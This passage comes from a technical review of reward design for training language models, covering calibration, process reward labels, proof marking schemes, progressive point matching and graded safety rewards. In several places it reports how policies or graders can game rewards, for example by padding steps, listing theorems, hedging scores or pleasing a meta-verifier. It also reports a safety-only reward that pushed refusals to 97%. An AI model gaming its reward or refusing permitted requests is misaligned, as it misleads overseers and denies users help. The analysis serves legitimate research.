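| Questions with missing paragraphs | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Questions with missing paragraphs | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
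| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The confidence term greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing calibration error on the first task from 0.37 to 0.34. But an error above 0.2 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and a user who relied on a 90% confidence threshold for those tasks would accept many wrong answers.

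When it is known in advance how heavily errors will count, training with a matching penalty may work better than RLCR. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their maths models with one trained in the style of RLCR. The two approaches did equally well when errors didn't count against the models, but training with a fixed penalty did better when they did, especially when they counted heavily.

### Withholding single claims

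For long answers, abstention on the whole question discards too much. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to abstain, its average $F_1$ fell from 65.6 to 30.2. Their own method applies a threshold to the steps of the model's reasoning instead. If including a correct step gains $u_1$ and including a wrong one loses $u_2$, a step is worth including when its probability of being correct is at least

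$$\frac{u_2}{u_1+u_2},$$

which is the abstention threshold with $k = u_2/u_1$.

The researchers used VeriScore to find the share of supported claims in each reasoning step, then marked the step reliable or unreliable depending on whether that share passed a cut-off. GPT-5 rewrote the final answer to leave out or soften anything that came from unreliable steps, and the researchers trained the model on the marked reasoning and the rewritten answer. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. A cut-off between 0.4 and 0.5 worked best. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so some of the gain could come from the model fitting that measure more closely.

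Such a model might keep the eight correct claims in the painkiller answer and tell the reader to check the leaflet for the maximum dose. Binary RAR would give this answer the same reward as one that states the right dose. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses this with a reward based on rubrics that list the information each answer should contain. If the rubric included the maximum dose, an answer that referred the reader to the leaflet would earn less than a complete one. If it also penalised a wrong dose, as the earlier rubric for this question does, that answer would still earn more than one that gave a dangerous dose.

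## Marking proofs and multi-step reasoning

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5, and a model writes:

1. There are 50 multiples of 2.
2. There are 10 multiples of 5.
3. No number is in both groups, so the total is 50 + 10 = 60.

The final answer is right, but only the first of the three steps is correct. In the second step, the model missed ten of the 20 multiples of 5. In the third, it counted ten other numbers, such as 30, twice because they are in both groups, so the errors cancel. A reward for the right final answer would reinforce all three steps, even though the same steps would probably lead to a wrong answer on the next question.

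In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the right answer. Many of these solutions contained faulty steps, and the share was larger on harder problems. A developer who wants sound reasoning therefore has to label the steps as well as the final answer.

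### Labels for single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. To train one, people can mark every step good, neutral or bad. In the example, step 1 is good and the other two are bad. A remark that 60 is an even number would be neutral, since it is true but doesn't help. If the developer needs yes-or-no labels, someone has to decide whether neutral steps count as good. If neutral steps do count as good, and the reward is the average step score, a policy can raise its reward by padding the solution with them.

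The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later work such as Math-Shepherd automated it. As *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains, a model writes several continuations from each step, and the label depends on how many reach the known answer. If $k$ of $K$ continuations do, the two usual labels, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out, are

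$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{K}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0. \end{cases}$$

With eight continuations from each step, the example might get these labels:

| Step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 60 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |

After step 2, a continuation can reach 60 by correcting the mistake or by making a second mistake that cancels it. After step 3, the total is already written down. The hard label therefore marks every step as good, and the soft label is highest for a wrong step. Both labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer later, not whether the step itself is correct.

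### Hard or soft labels?

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues for keeping the frequency as a soft label, because a value near 0.5 has a weaker effect on training than a value near 0 or 1. This makes sense if 0.5 means the step's correctness is uncertain, but a correct step early in a hard problem can also get 0.5, or much less, because the model often fails later.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two labels on 3 million training examples, with eight continuations per step. The resulting process reward models performed about equally well. The researchers then had an AI judge check every solution and kept only those where the judge and the sampled continuations agreed about where the error was. When models were trained on the remaining 1.5 million examples, hard labels did clearly better.

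The filter probably helped hard labels more because it removes solutions whose hard labels conflict with the judge's verdict but doesn't change the values of soft labels. A correct step that led to the right answer in only two of eight continuations still has a soft label of 0.25. The researchers also describe different loss functions for the two kinds of label, cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones, which could explain some of the gap. The result is good evidence for hard labels after a second check has filtered them, but weaker evidence against soft labels in general.

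They also tried different cut-offs for the hard label. The most lenient rule, which marks a step wrong only if all eight continuations fail, worked best. Suppose a correct step on a hard problem leads to the right answer 30% of the time. The lenient rule mislabels it 6% of the time, while a rule that requires four successes mislabels it 81% of the time. However, if a wrong step still leads to the right answer 10% of the time, the lenient rule passes it in 57% of cases. An AI judge can catch some of these wrong steps.

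Where the labels came from mattered more than how many there were. The table compares process reward models trained on four sets of labels. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none, and its score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The last column shows how often the final answer was right when the model picked the solution it rated best out of eight.

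| Step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels worked best for finding errors and used the least data. Labels from continuations looked best for picking solutions, but that test checks only the final answer, so a solution with cancelling errors, like the one above, would pass. None of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a faulty step, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K.

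Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% at picking solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, used as a judge, already scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, so developers should compare any process reward model with a strong reasoning model.

The labels also determine how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. When each score measures whether a step is correct, it makes sense to take the lowest score or multiply the scores together. When each score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last one already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. This was supported by Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the last score worked best for models trained on continuations and the product or minimum worked best for the others.

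### Marking proofs from 0 to 7

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, and a proof can be wrong in one place and still contain most of a correct argument. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset for testing how well AI judges mark such proofs. It contains 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

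Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions. Each scheme lists results that earn points, observations that earn none, and flaws that lose points. The scheme for one problem about polynomials gives 1 point for simplifying the problem, 2 for showing that two polynomials share a zero coefficient, 2 for deducing that another polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving that this is impossible if all its roots are real and distinct. A proof that stops after the shared coefficient can get at most 3 points, and one that reaches the last step but proves it incorrectly can get at most 5.

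The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality. Their most serious complaint about early versions was that many gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. A policy trained on such a scheme could earn points by listing relevant theorems.

In slides about the project, Ma and colleagues explain that without a clear scheme, partial marks are subjective and vary between solutions. Two experts can agree that a proof is incomplete and still disagree about whether the missing part was most of the work. With the schemes, two experts' marks were within a point of each other on 87.5% of the solutions they both graded. The study doesn't report the same figure for experts without a scheme, but it measures how much schemes help AI judges. The table gives the average difference between the AI judges' marks and the experts'.

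| AI judge | Scheme and reference solution | Scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 overmarked proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points, and it gave good proofs lower marks than it did with both. It gave one proof full marks without the scheme, but 1 out of 7 with it, after it identified that a key inequality failed. Such a judge would narrow the gap in marks between bad and good proofs, which would weaken the training signal.

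The best judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3. Its average error was 0.93, and it came within a point of the experts on 78% of proofs. It sometimes gave high marks to proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure but relied on a false claim. It also sometimes penalised a correct proof for including an abandoned first attempt.

These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy a little. The experts used the same schemes as the judges and could consult an AI-generated judgement before they decided on a mark. When o3 used a newly generated scheme from the same model and prompt, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced another set of proof problems with its own automatic grader, but still relied on human experts for its main results.

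Ma and colleagues also compared graded and binary judges at choosing the best of 16 proofs by o3 on 29 problems. Experts gave the proofs ProofGrader chose an average of 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those a binary judge chose and 4.62 for the best available. A binary judge is at a disadvantage in this task because it cannot rank the proofs it accepts or those it rejects. ProofGrader also had the marking scheme and five attempts, so not all of the gap is due to the scale. The experiment also doesn't show how a policy trained on either score would perform.

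### The three-level score in DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a coarser scale to train a model that writes proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. A promising start, which could earn 2 or 3 points out of 7 in ProofBench, therefore scores 0.

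Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the researchers used those scores to train a grader by reinforcement learning. If the mathematician's score is $s$ and the grader's is $s'$, the grader's reward is $1-|s'-s|$. This partial credit for near misses can encourage hedging. Suppose the grader assigns probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% to the right score being 0, 0.5 and 1. Its expected reward is 0.6 if it gives 0.5, but only 0.5 if it gives 0 or 1. The grader therefore does best by giving the least likely score, so a 0.5 might reflect its uncertainty rather than a minor flaw in the proof.

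A grader can also give a flawed proof the right score but invent the errors that justify it. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and support the score. They multiplied the grader's reward for accurate scoring by the meta-verifier's mark, so accurate scores could not make up for invented errors. The average quality of the grader's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. That rise may partly reflect the grader learning to get higher marks from the meta-verifier, not better analysis.

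The proof writer has to assess its own proof too. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%, which gives these maximum rewards:

| True score of the proof | Score the writer claims | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy always earns more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it. If every proof in a GRPO group fails, the policy can still learn to recognise that they are wrong, as long as some self-assessments are more honest than others.

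As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the researchers automated the labelling of new proofs. The grader analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no problems in any analysis, the proof gets a 1. The researchers send the remaining proofs to experts or drop them from the dataset. By the last two rounds of training, this procedure had replaced human labelling.

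Taking the lowest confirmed score makes more sense for proofs than taking an average, because one real gap invalidates a proof however many graders miss it. Some papers use stricter versions of this rule. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight checks accept it, and in the tests for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a single 0 among 64 gradings makes the final score 0. If each check has a 30% chance of finding a fatal flaw and the checks are independent, at least one of eight checks will find it 94% of the time. But wrong rejections also add up. If each check wrongly rejects 3% of good proofs, 64 independent checks will reject 86% of them. DeepSeek's confirmation step guards against such wrong rejections.

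Using a lot of computation for each problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results show that a model trained with a three-level score can become a strong proof writer. Shao and colleagues compared their model with other companies' models but not with a version trained on binary scores, so it is unclear how much the middle level contributed.

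### Graded and binary rewards for proofs

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, used ProofBench's method of writing marking schemes to train a model with only 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning with marks from 0 to 7. Reinforcement learning raised the model's ProofBench score from 33.3% to 44.9% but hardly changed its score on IMO-style problems (39.5% to 40.0%). An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking, although the AI judge was sometimes slightly generous. These results are encouraging for graded marks, but they don't isolate the effect of the marking scale either.

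Formal verification allows a cleaner comparison, because a program can check each part of a proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models to write code together with a proof that it works. It compared a graded reward, which depended on how many of the required conditions the verifier could prove, with a binary reward, which was 1 only if the whole proof succeeded. On writing code, the success rate was 93.5% with the graded reward and 71.0% with the binary one. On repairing the annotations the verifier needs, it was 76.7% with the graded reward and 75.2% with the binary one.

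The graded reward helped because it could still rank attempts when every attempt in a group failed. It may have worked better here than the share of tests passed did in ordinary programming because a proved condition holds for every input, while a test covers only one. Finer rewards also helped in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), where rewarding both the finished proof and its individual steps worked better than rewarding either alone. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

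Binary rewards can also make a grader careless during training. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that graders are often too lenient at the start of training. With a binary reward, a grader gets the same score for accepting a correct proof whether it checks the proof carefully or barely at all, so training can reinforce short, careless approvals. The researchers kept the binary reward and corrected this by changing how much weight training gives to short and long responses.

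### Progressive point matching

A policy may never solve a long problem, even if it can do most of the steps. If a solution has 24 steps and the policy gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the problem in only 0.5% of attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) rewards the policy for each intermediate result it reaches.

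A language model first extracts these results, called reasoning points, from one reference solution. The last point, $g$, is the final answer. The method divides an attempt into segments, and an AI judge counts how many points the attempt has reached by the end of each one. If that count is $\phi_k$ after segment $k$, the segment earns

$$r_k = \phi_k - \phi_{k-1}.$$

A segment that repeats earlier work earns nothing, and the rewards add up to the number of points reached. On its own, this reward could favour an attempt that follows the reference solution but fails over one that finds the answer by another route. Fu and colleagues correct this by counting a point as reached once the attempt has reached every later point that depends on it. Since every point leads to the answer, reaching the answer earns full credit. With four intermediate points and a final answer, the total rewards, as a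 share of the maximum, are:

| Attempt | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches all four intermediate points but not the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reaches the answer by another route | 0.2 | 1 |
| Almost completes another route | 0 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues prove that the corrected reward has the same best policies as a reward for the final answer alone. This holds because the total can never exceed the number of points, and an attempt gets that maximum only by reaching the answer. A policy that always reaches the answer is therefore best under both rewards.

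The theorem assumes that such a policy exists. Suppose instead that one policy always reaches the four intermediate points but never the answer, and another reaches the answer half the time and a single point otherwise. The first earns 0.8 on average and the second 0.6, although only the second ever solves the problem. The correction therefore does not rule out the kind of stalling that Shang and colleagues analysed. It also gives full credit for any right answer, so the example with two cancelling errors at the start of this section would earn the maximum.

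The researchers tested the method with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on artificial maths problems of increasing length. The table gives the percentage solved after the same amount of training.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| AI judge checks the logic of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, one reward for the whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
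| Points reached, a reward for each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Rewarding the final answer was enough on short problems. Rewarding progress helped a lot on longer ones, but on the longest it helped only when each segment had its own reward. Checking whether the reasoning was logical did not help, perhaps because a segment can be correct without bringing the solution any closer.

The gains on real competition problems were less consistent. Point matching led to a higher success rate than a reward for the final answer on the training problems (25.8% against 20.3%) and on held-out problems (45.9% against 44.1%). It did better on one 2025 competition (37.9% against 35.4%) and worse on another (53.5% against 56.0%). The method was more useful on problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, where it beat every alternative the researchers tried.

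On those problems, a shorter length limit in training worked surprisingly well. The policy learned to guess the answer early when it was limited to 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000, it could not finish, so it learned only from intermediate points. It then did better when the researchers let it write 16,000 tokens.

### Solutions that take another route

Point matching treats an alternative to the reference solution fairly only if it succeeds. An attempt one step from completing a valid alternative can earn nothing, while one that copies the first half of the reference solution earns half the reward. If each segment's reward affects only that segment, even a successful alternative gets all its credit at the end and none for its earlier steps. Training may therefore push the policy towards the reference route on hard problems, where few attempts succeed.

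Marking schemes have the same problem. In ProofBench, the experts could give credit for valid alternatives, but they noticed that the generated schemes usually divided the points among the steps of the official solution. For one problem, the competition's own scheme instead gave partial marks according to the strength of the bound the student proved. This kind of scheme rewards progress by any method, so it is preferable when a problem has a natural measure of progress.

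Telling the judge to accept alternative approaches helps only if it can recognise valid ones. The average error of o3 was 0.96 when it could give equal credit for other approaches and 1.10 when it had to follow the marking scheme strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the strict instruction (1.23 against 1.34), probably because it otherwise gave too much credit to unfamiliar arguments.

A developer can reduce the problem by collecting several reference solutions. ProofBench's instructions for writing schemes allow a separate list of points for each approach, and a proof receives its highest score from any single list. The judge must not add points from different lists, because a policy could then earn a high mark by starting three proofs without finishing any.

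## Labelling answers that are partly safe

Developers often label an answer as either safe or unsafe, and have trained models to sort requests in the same way. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong, using two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

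A single flag merges four judgements:

| Judgement | What the labeller looks at | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The request alone | Benign, dual-use (it could serve good or bad ends), malicious |
| Content | The answer, compared with a written policy | Allowed or not, and the category of harm |
| Severity | The harm if someone acts on the answer | From none to death |
| Helpfulness | The answer, compared with the user's goal | From useless to complete |

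The painkiller answer responds to a benign request and is mostly helpful, but one claim in it could injure the reader. A reply to a malicious request might contain only information found in any encyclopedia. A labeller could flag both as "unsafe", though the painkiller answer needs one correction and the other reply may need to be replaced with a refusal.

Severity needs its own scale. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated bad medical advice on the World Health Organization's levels of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The wrong maximum dose could fall almost anywhere on this scale, depending on the drug and how far the dose exceeds the one in the leaflet.

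### Do severity levels improve safety classifiers?

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels requests and answers for another system. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained one with severity levels from 0 to 4 for each of 11 topics. For invasion of privacy, a level 1 answer discusses the behaviour, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 gives detailed ones, and level 4 gives instructions someone could act on at once.

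The abstract says that severity levels significantly improve the detection of harmful answers, but the paper's ablation does not support this. Without severity labels, the 8-billion-parameter classifier's average F1 score on public benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 84.5, and its detection rate on the researchers' own test fell from 79.2% to 78.9%. Adding yes-or-no labels to the training did help the classifier predict severity, raising its F1 score on that task from 69.3 to 78.4.

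Measuring severity still requires severity labels, because a classifier's confidence is a poor substitute. Two of the three classifiers that Yin and colleagues examined gave harmful answers an average "unsafe" probability above 0.9 at every severity level.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests a middle label, "controversial", for content whose safety depends on context or policy. A developer can treat content with this label as unsafe or as safe. The table shows the report's average F1 scores over seven benchmarks of requests and seven of answers.

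| Labels in training | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe only | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| With "controversial", counted as unsafe | 85.6 | 83.1 |
| With "controversial", counted as safe | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| With "controversial", better choice for each benchmark | 89.4 | 83.4 |

With one fixed rule for all benchmarks, the middle label did not help on requests, and most of its small gain on answers came from a single test set. It helped a lot when the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark, because the benchmarks follow different policies. A middle label is therefore useful to a developer who knows which policy an application needs and can set the cut-off to match.

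Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, report a clearer gain. They trained classifiers for images and text on 1.5 million examples labelled with five ordered levels, and these beat versions trained on binary labels at all three model sizes. But for requests and answers, the levels reflect how far three existing classifiers agreed. The top level means all three labelled the content unsafe, and the middle levels mean they disagreed. A mild harm that all three flag therefore gets the top level, while a lethal detail that one misses gets a lower level. The experiment supports keeping disagreement in the labels but provides little evidence about labelling by severity.

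Some developers collect a middle label and then discard it. Human annotators labelled 29,048 examples for *Aegis2.0* (2025), and 3,840 of these received a majority label of "Needs Caution". The researchers counted all 3,840 as safe when they trained their models. Even classifiers that output a score have difficulty identifying the middle level. In tests for *SEA-Guard* (2026), every classifier had trouble separating sensitive content, the middle level, from the levels on either side.

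### Several categories of harm

An answer that helps someone find and threaten a former partner invades privacy and encourages violence. With separate labels for the two, a developer can set a stricter limit for violence than for privacy, or see which kind of failure is becoming more common. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts several such labels and uses fixed rules to combine them into a final verdict.

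There is little evidence that training on multiple categories per example works better than training on one, partly because examples in the data rarely have more than one. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that only 13 of 25,997 unsafe labels in its main training set had two categories. One of the resulting classifiers never gave a test example more than one category, although its format allowed several. The large dataset by Wang and colleagues also assigns each unsafe example only one of 15 categories. To get multiple labels per example, a developer has to ask annotators about each category separately, because they usually stop after finding one if they can.

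### Graded safety scores as rewards

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) derived two rewards from a safety judge's estimate of the probability $p$ that an answer is harmful. The graded reward was $1-p$, and the binary reward was 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and two runs for each reward.

Under the binary reward, all eight answers got the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% under the graded reward. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 28.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test. The binary reward reduced this rate to 16.3% and 16.7% in the two runs, and the graded reward reduced it to 4.0% and 15.3%. According to a second classifier, harmful answers that the judge confidently labelled safe became more common with the binary reward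 and rarer with the graded one.

This is moderate evidence for a graded reward, given the large difference between the two graded runs. However, the grade measures the judge's doubt, so $1-p$ would rank an answer that is certain to cause mild harm below one that has a small chance of causing severe harm. Lee and colleagues did not test rewards with three or five levels of severity.

Other experiments give mixed support for finer rewards. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) links its denser safety reward to fewer needless refusals, often with safety unchanged or slightly lower. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), dense rewards for the final answer were not enough to teach a single model both to be safe and to avoid needless refusals.

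A reward for safety alone encourages refusal, whatever the reward's scale. The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for any other. The share of answers that a separate classifier judged safe rose from 65% to 100%, while the share of refusals rose from 13% to 97%.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI used an alternative, safe-completion training, for GPT-5. It begins with fine-tuning on examples of three response modes. The model answers harmless requests directly. When the policy restricts a topic without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail. For example, the policy allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves use but not detailed instructions. When the model cannot safely help even in part, it refuses, explains why and suggests alternatives. A user who states a harmful aim gets a refusal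 even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline violations of low severity. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's wider interests, for instance by offering a safer alternative. The reward is

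$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Giving credit for safer alternatives encourages refusals that include useful suggestions over bare refusals. Without that credit, any refusal would receive almost no reward, however useful its suggestions.

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The controlled one compared two models that differed only in safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The other compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. An AI judge graded four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same elsewhere, except for a small loss on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. It also raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than one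 point on a four-point scale.

People then compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | More helpful of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the share of answers that people rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe completion. The share for GPT-5 Thinking was half that for o3.

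The answers that were still unsafe also tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages count only unsafe answers, so they can fall even if the number of dangerous answers doesn't. For example, if a model gives 10 dangerous answers and its mild violations rise from 10 to 90, the dangerous share falls from 50% to 10%. The improvement here is real because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall.

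OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models. Its main safety measure was also binary, even though the training reward was graded. The human reviewers rated safety from 0 to 3, but the researchers counted both "borderline safe" and "safe" as safe, which hid the difference between them. The average rating in the controlled pair rose only from 2.51 to 2.57. Safe-completion training also changes the example answers, the credit for alternatives and the safety score together, so the results are good evidence for the whole method but only weak evidence for grading safety. A version with the same helpfulness score and a binary safety score would have tested the grading itself.

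### The weakness of multiplying the scores

If the two scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of 0 gets 0 however helpful it is, but helpfulness can still make up for a moderate loss of safety. The table compares the product with three other rules, using four answers a policy might give to a question about car thieves' methods. A gate gives an answer its helpfulness score only if its safety score $s$ is 1. The last column adds a penalty of $s-1$ for answers that fail the gate.

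| Answer | $s$ | $h$ | $h \cdot s$ | $h \cdot s^2$ | Gate | Gate and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account with one usable detail | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Broad overview | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product gives the account with the usable detail a higher reward than the safe overview. This happens whenever a fully helpful unsafe answer has a safety score higher than the safe answer's helpfulness score. If these four answers form a GRPO group, the account gets an advantage of +1.17 and the overview gets +0.81.

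Squaring the safety score ranks the overview first, but the account is still above the group's mean, with an advantage of +0.66, so training would continue to reinforce it. A higher power helps, but no single power is enough for every prompt. If the best safe answer has a helpfulness score of only 0.1, the account still outscores it by 0.22 to 0.10 when the safety score is cubed.

The gate gives the account an advantage of −0.58. However, it gives the same reward to the account, the step-by-step instructions and the bare refusal, so training cannot favour the least harmful of them. The product similarly gives a bare refusal with no helpfulness the same reward as the most dangerous answer. Adding the penalty gives all four answers different rewards, with advantages of −1.41 for the instructions, −0.32 for the account and +0.41 for the refusal.

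*RefineDrive* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, already combines hard limits with grades in this way. A planned route earns a reward for progress only if it meets every hard safety condition. A graded safety score still distinguishes near misses from serious failures, and wide safety margins from narrow ones.

The Qwen team's second reward steeply penalised refusals and unsafe answers. It capped the helpfulness score at −5 for a refusal and at −10 for an unsafe answer. According to a classifier, the trained model refused 5% of requests and gave safe answers to 98%, up from 65% before training. A larger AI judge rated 86.5% of answers safe, up from 47.5%. All the training prompts were harmful, yet this reward penalises every refusal, so it would suit a policy that asks for safe alternatives better than one that requires refusals.

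If a reward adds the scores for safety and helpfulness instead of multiplying them, their weights matter a great deal. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the safety weight was about the same as the penalty for needless refusals, the model swung between refusing too much and helping with unsafe requests. The researchers had to make the safety weight much larger.

### Strict criteria in RUBAS

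*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple labels to train AI agents, which act through software tools. It scores each run on four dimensions: which tools the agent used, what data it passed to them, whether its final response was safe, and how helpful it was. Each dimension consists of yes-or-no criteria, nearly all of which a program can check. The total score is a weighted average in which helpfulness has the largest weight for benign requests and none for harmful ones.

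Some criteria are strict, and breaking one gives the whole dimension a penalty score. This is weaker than a gate on the total reward. For sensitive requests, the weights are 2.5 for tools, 2 for data, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness. Dimension scores normally run from −1 to 1. If a broken rule about tools brings that dimension down to −1 and the others are perfect, the agent still earns

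$$\frac{-2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 2.5}{8.5} = 0.41.$$

An agent could therefore use a forbidden tool and still get a positive reward. To rule this out, the strict criterion has to apply to the total reward.

The method did better than binary rewards, by a margin that varied between models. The table shows average risk across four safety benchmarks (lower is better) and a score for correct tool use.

| Reward | Risk, Qwen3-8B | Tool use, Qwen3-8B | Risk, Qwen3-14B | Tool use, Qwen3-14B |
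|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Binary, fixed rules | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| Binary, safety classifier | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 |

On a third model, training collapsed with both binary rewards, while RUBAS reduced risk from 37.1 to 28.2. These results favour detailed labels for agents, but Loye and colleagues did not test the method without its strict criteria. More labels did not always improve safety, because when they removed the dimension for data passed to tools, the safety score rose by 6.2 points and tool use fell by 3.8.

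### Does help change with intent?

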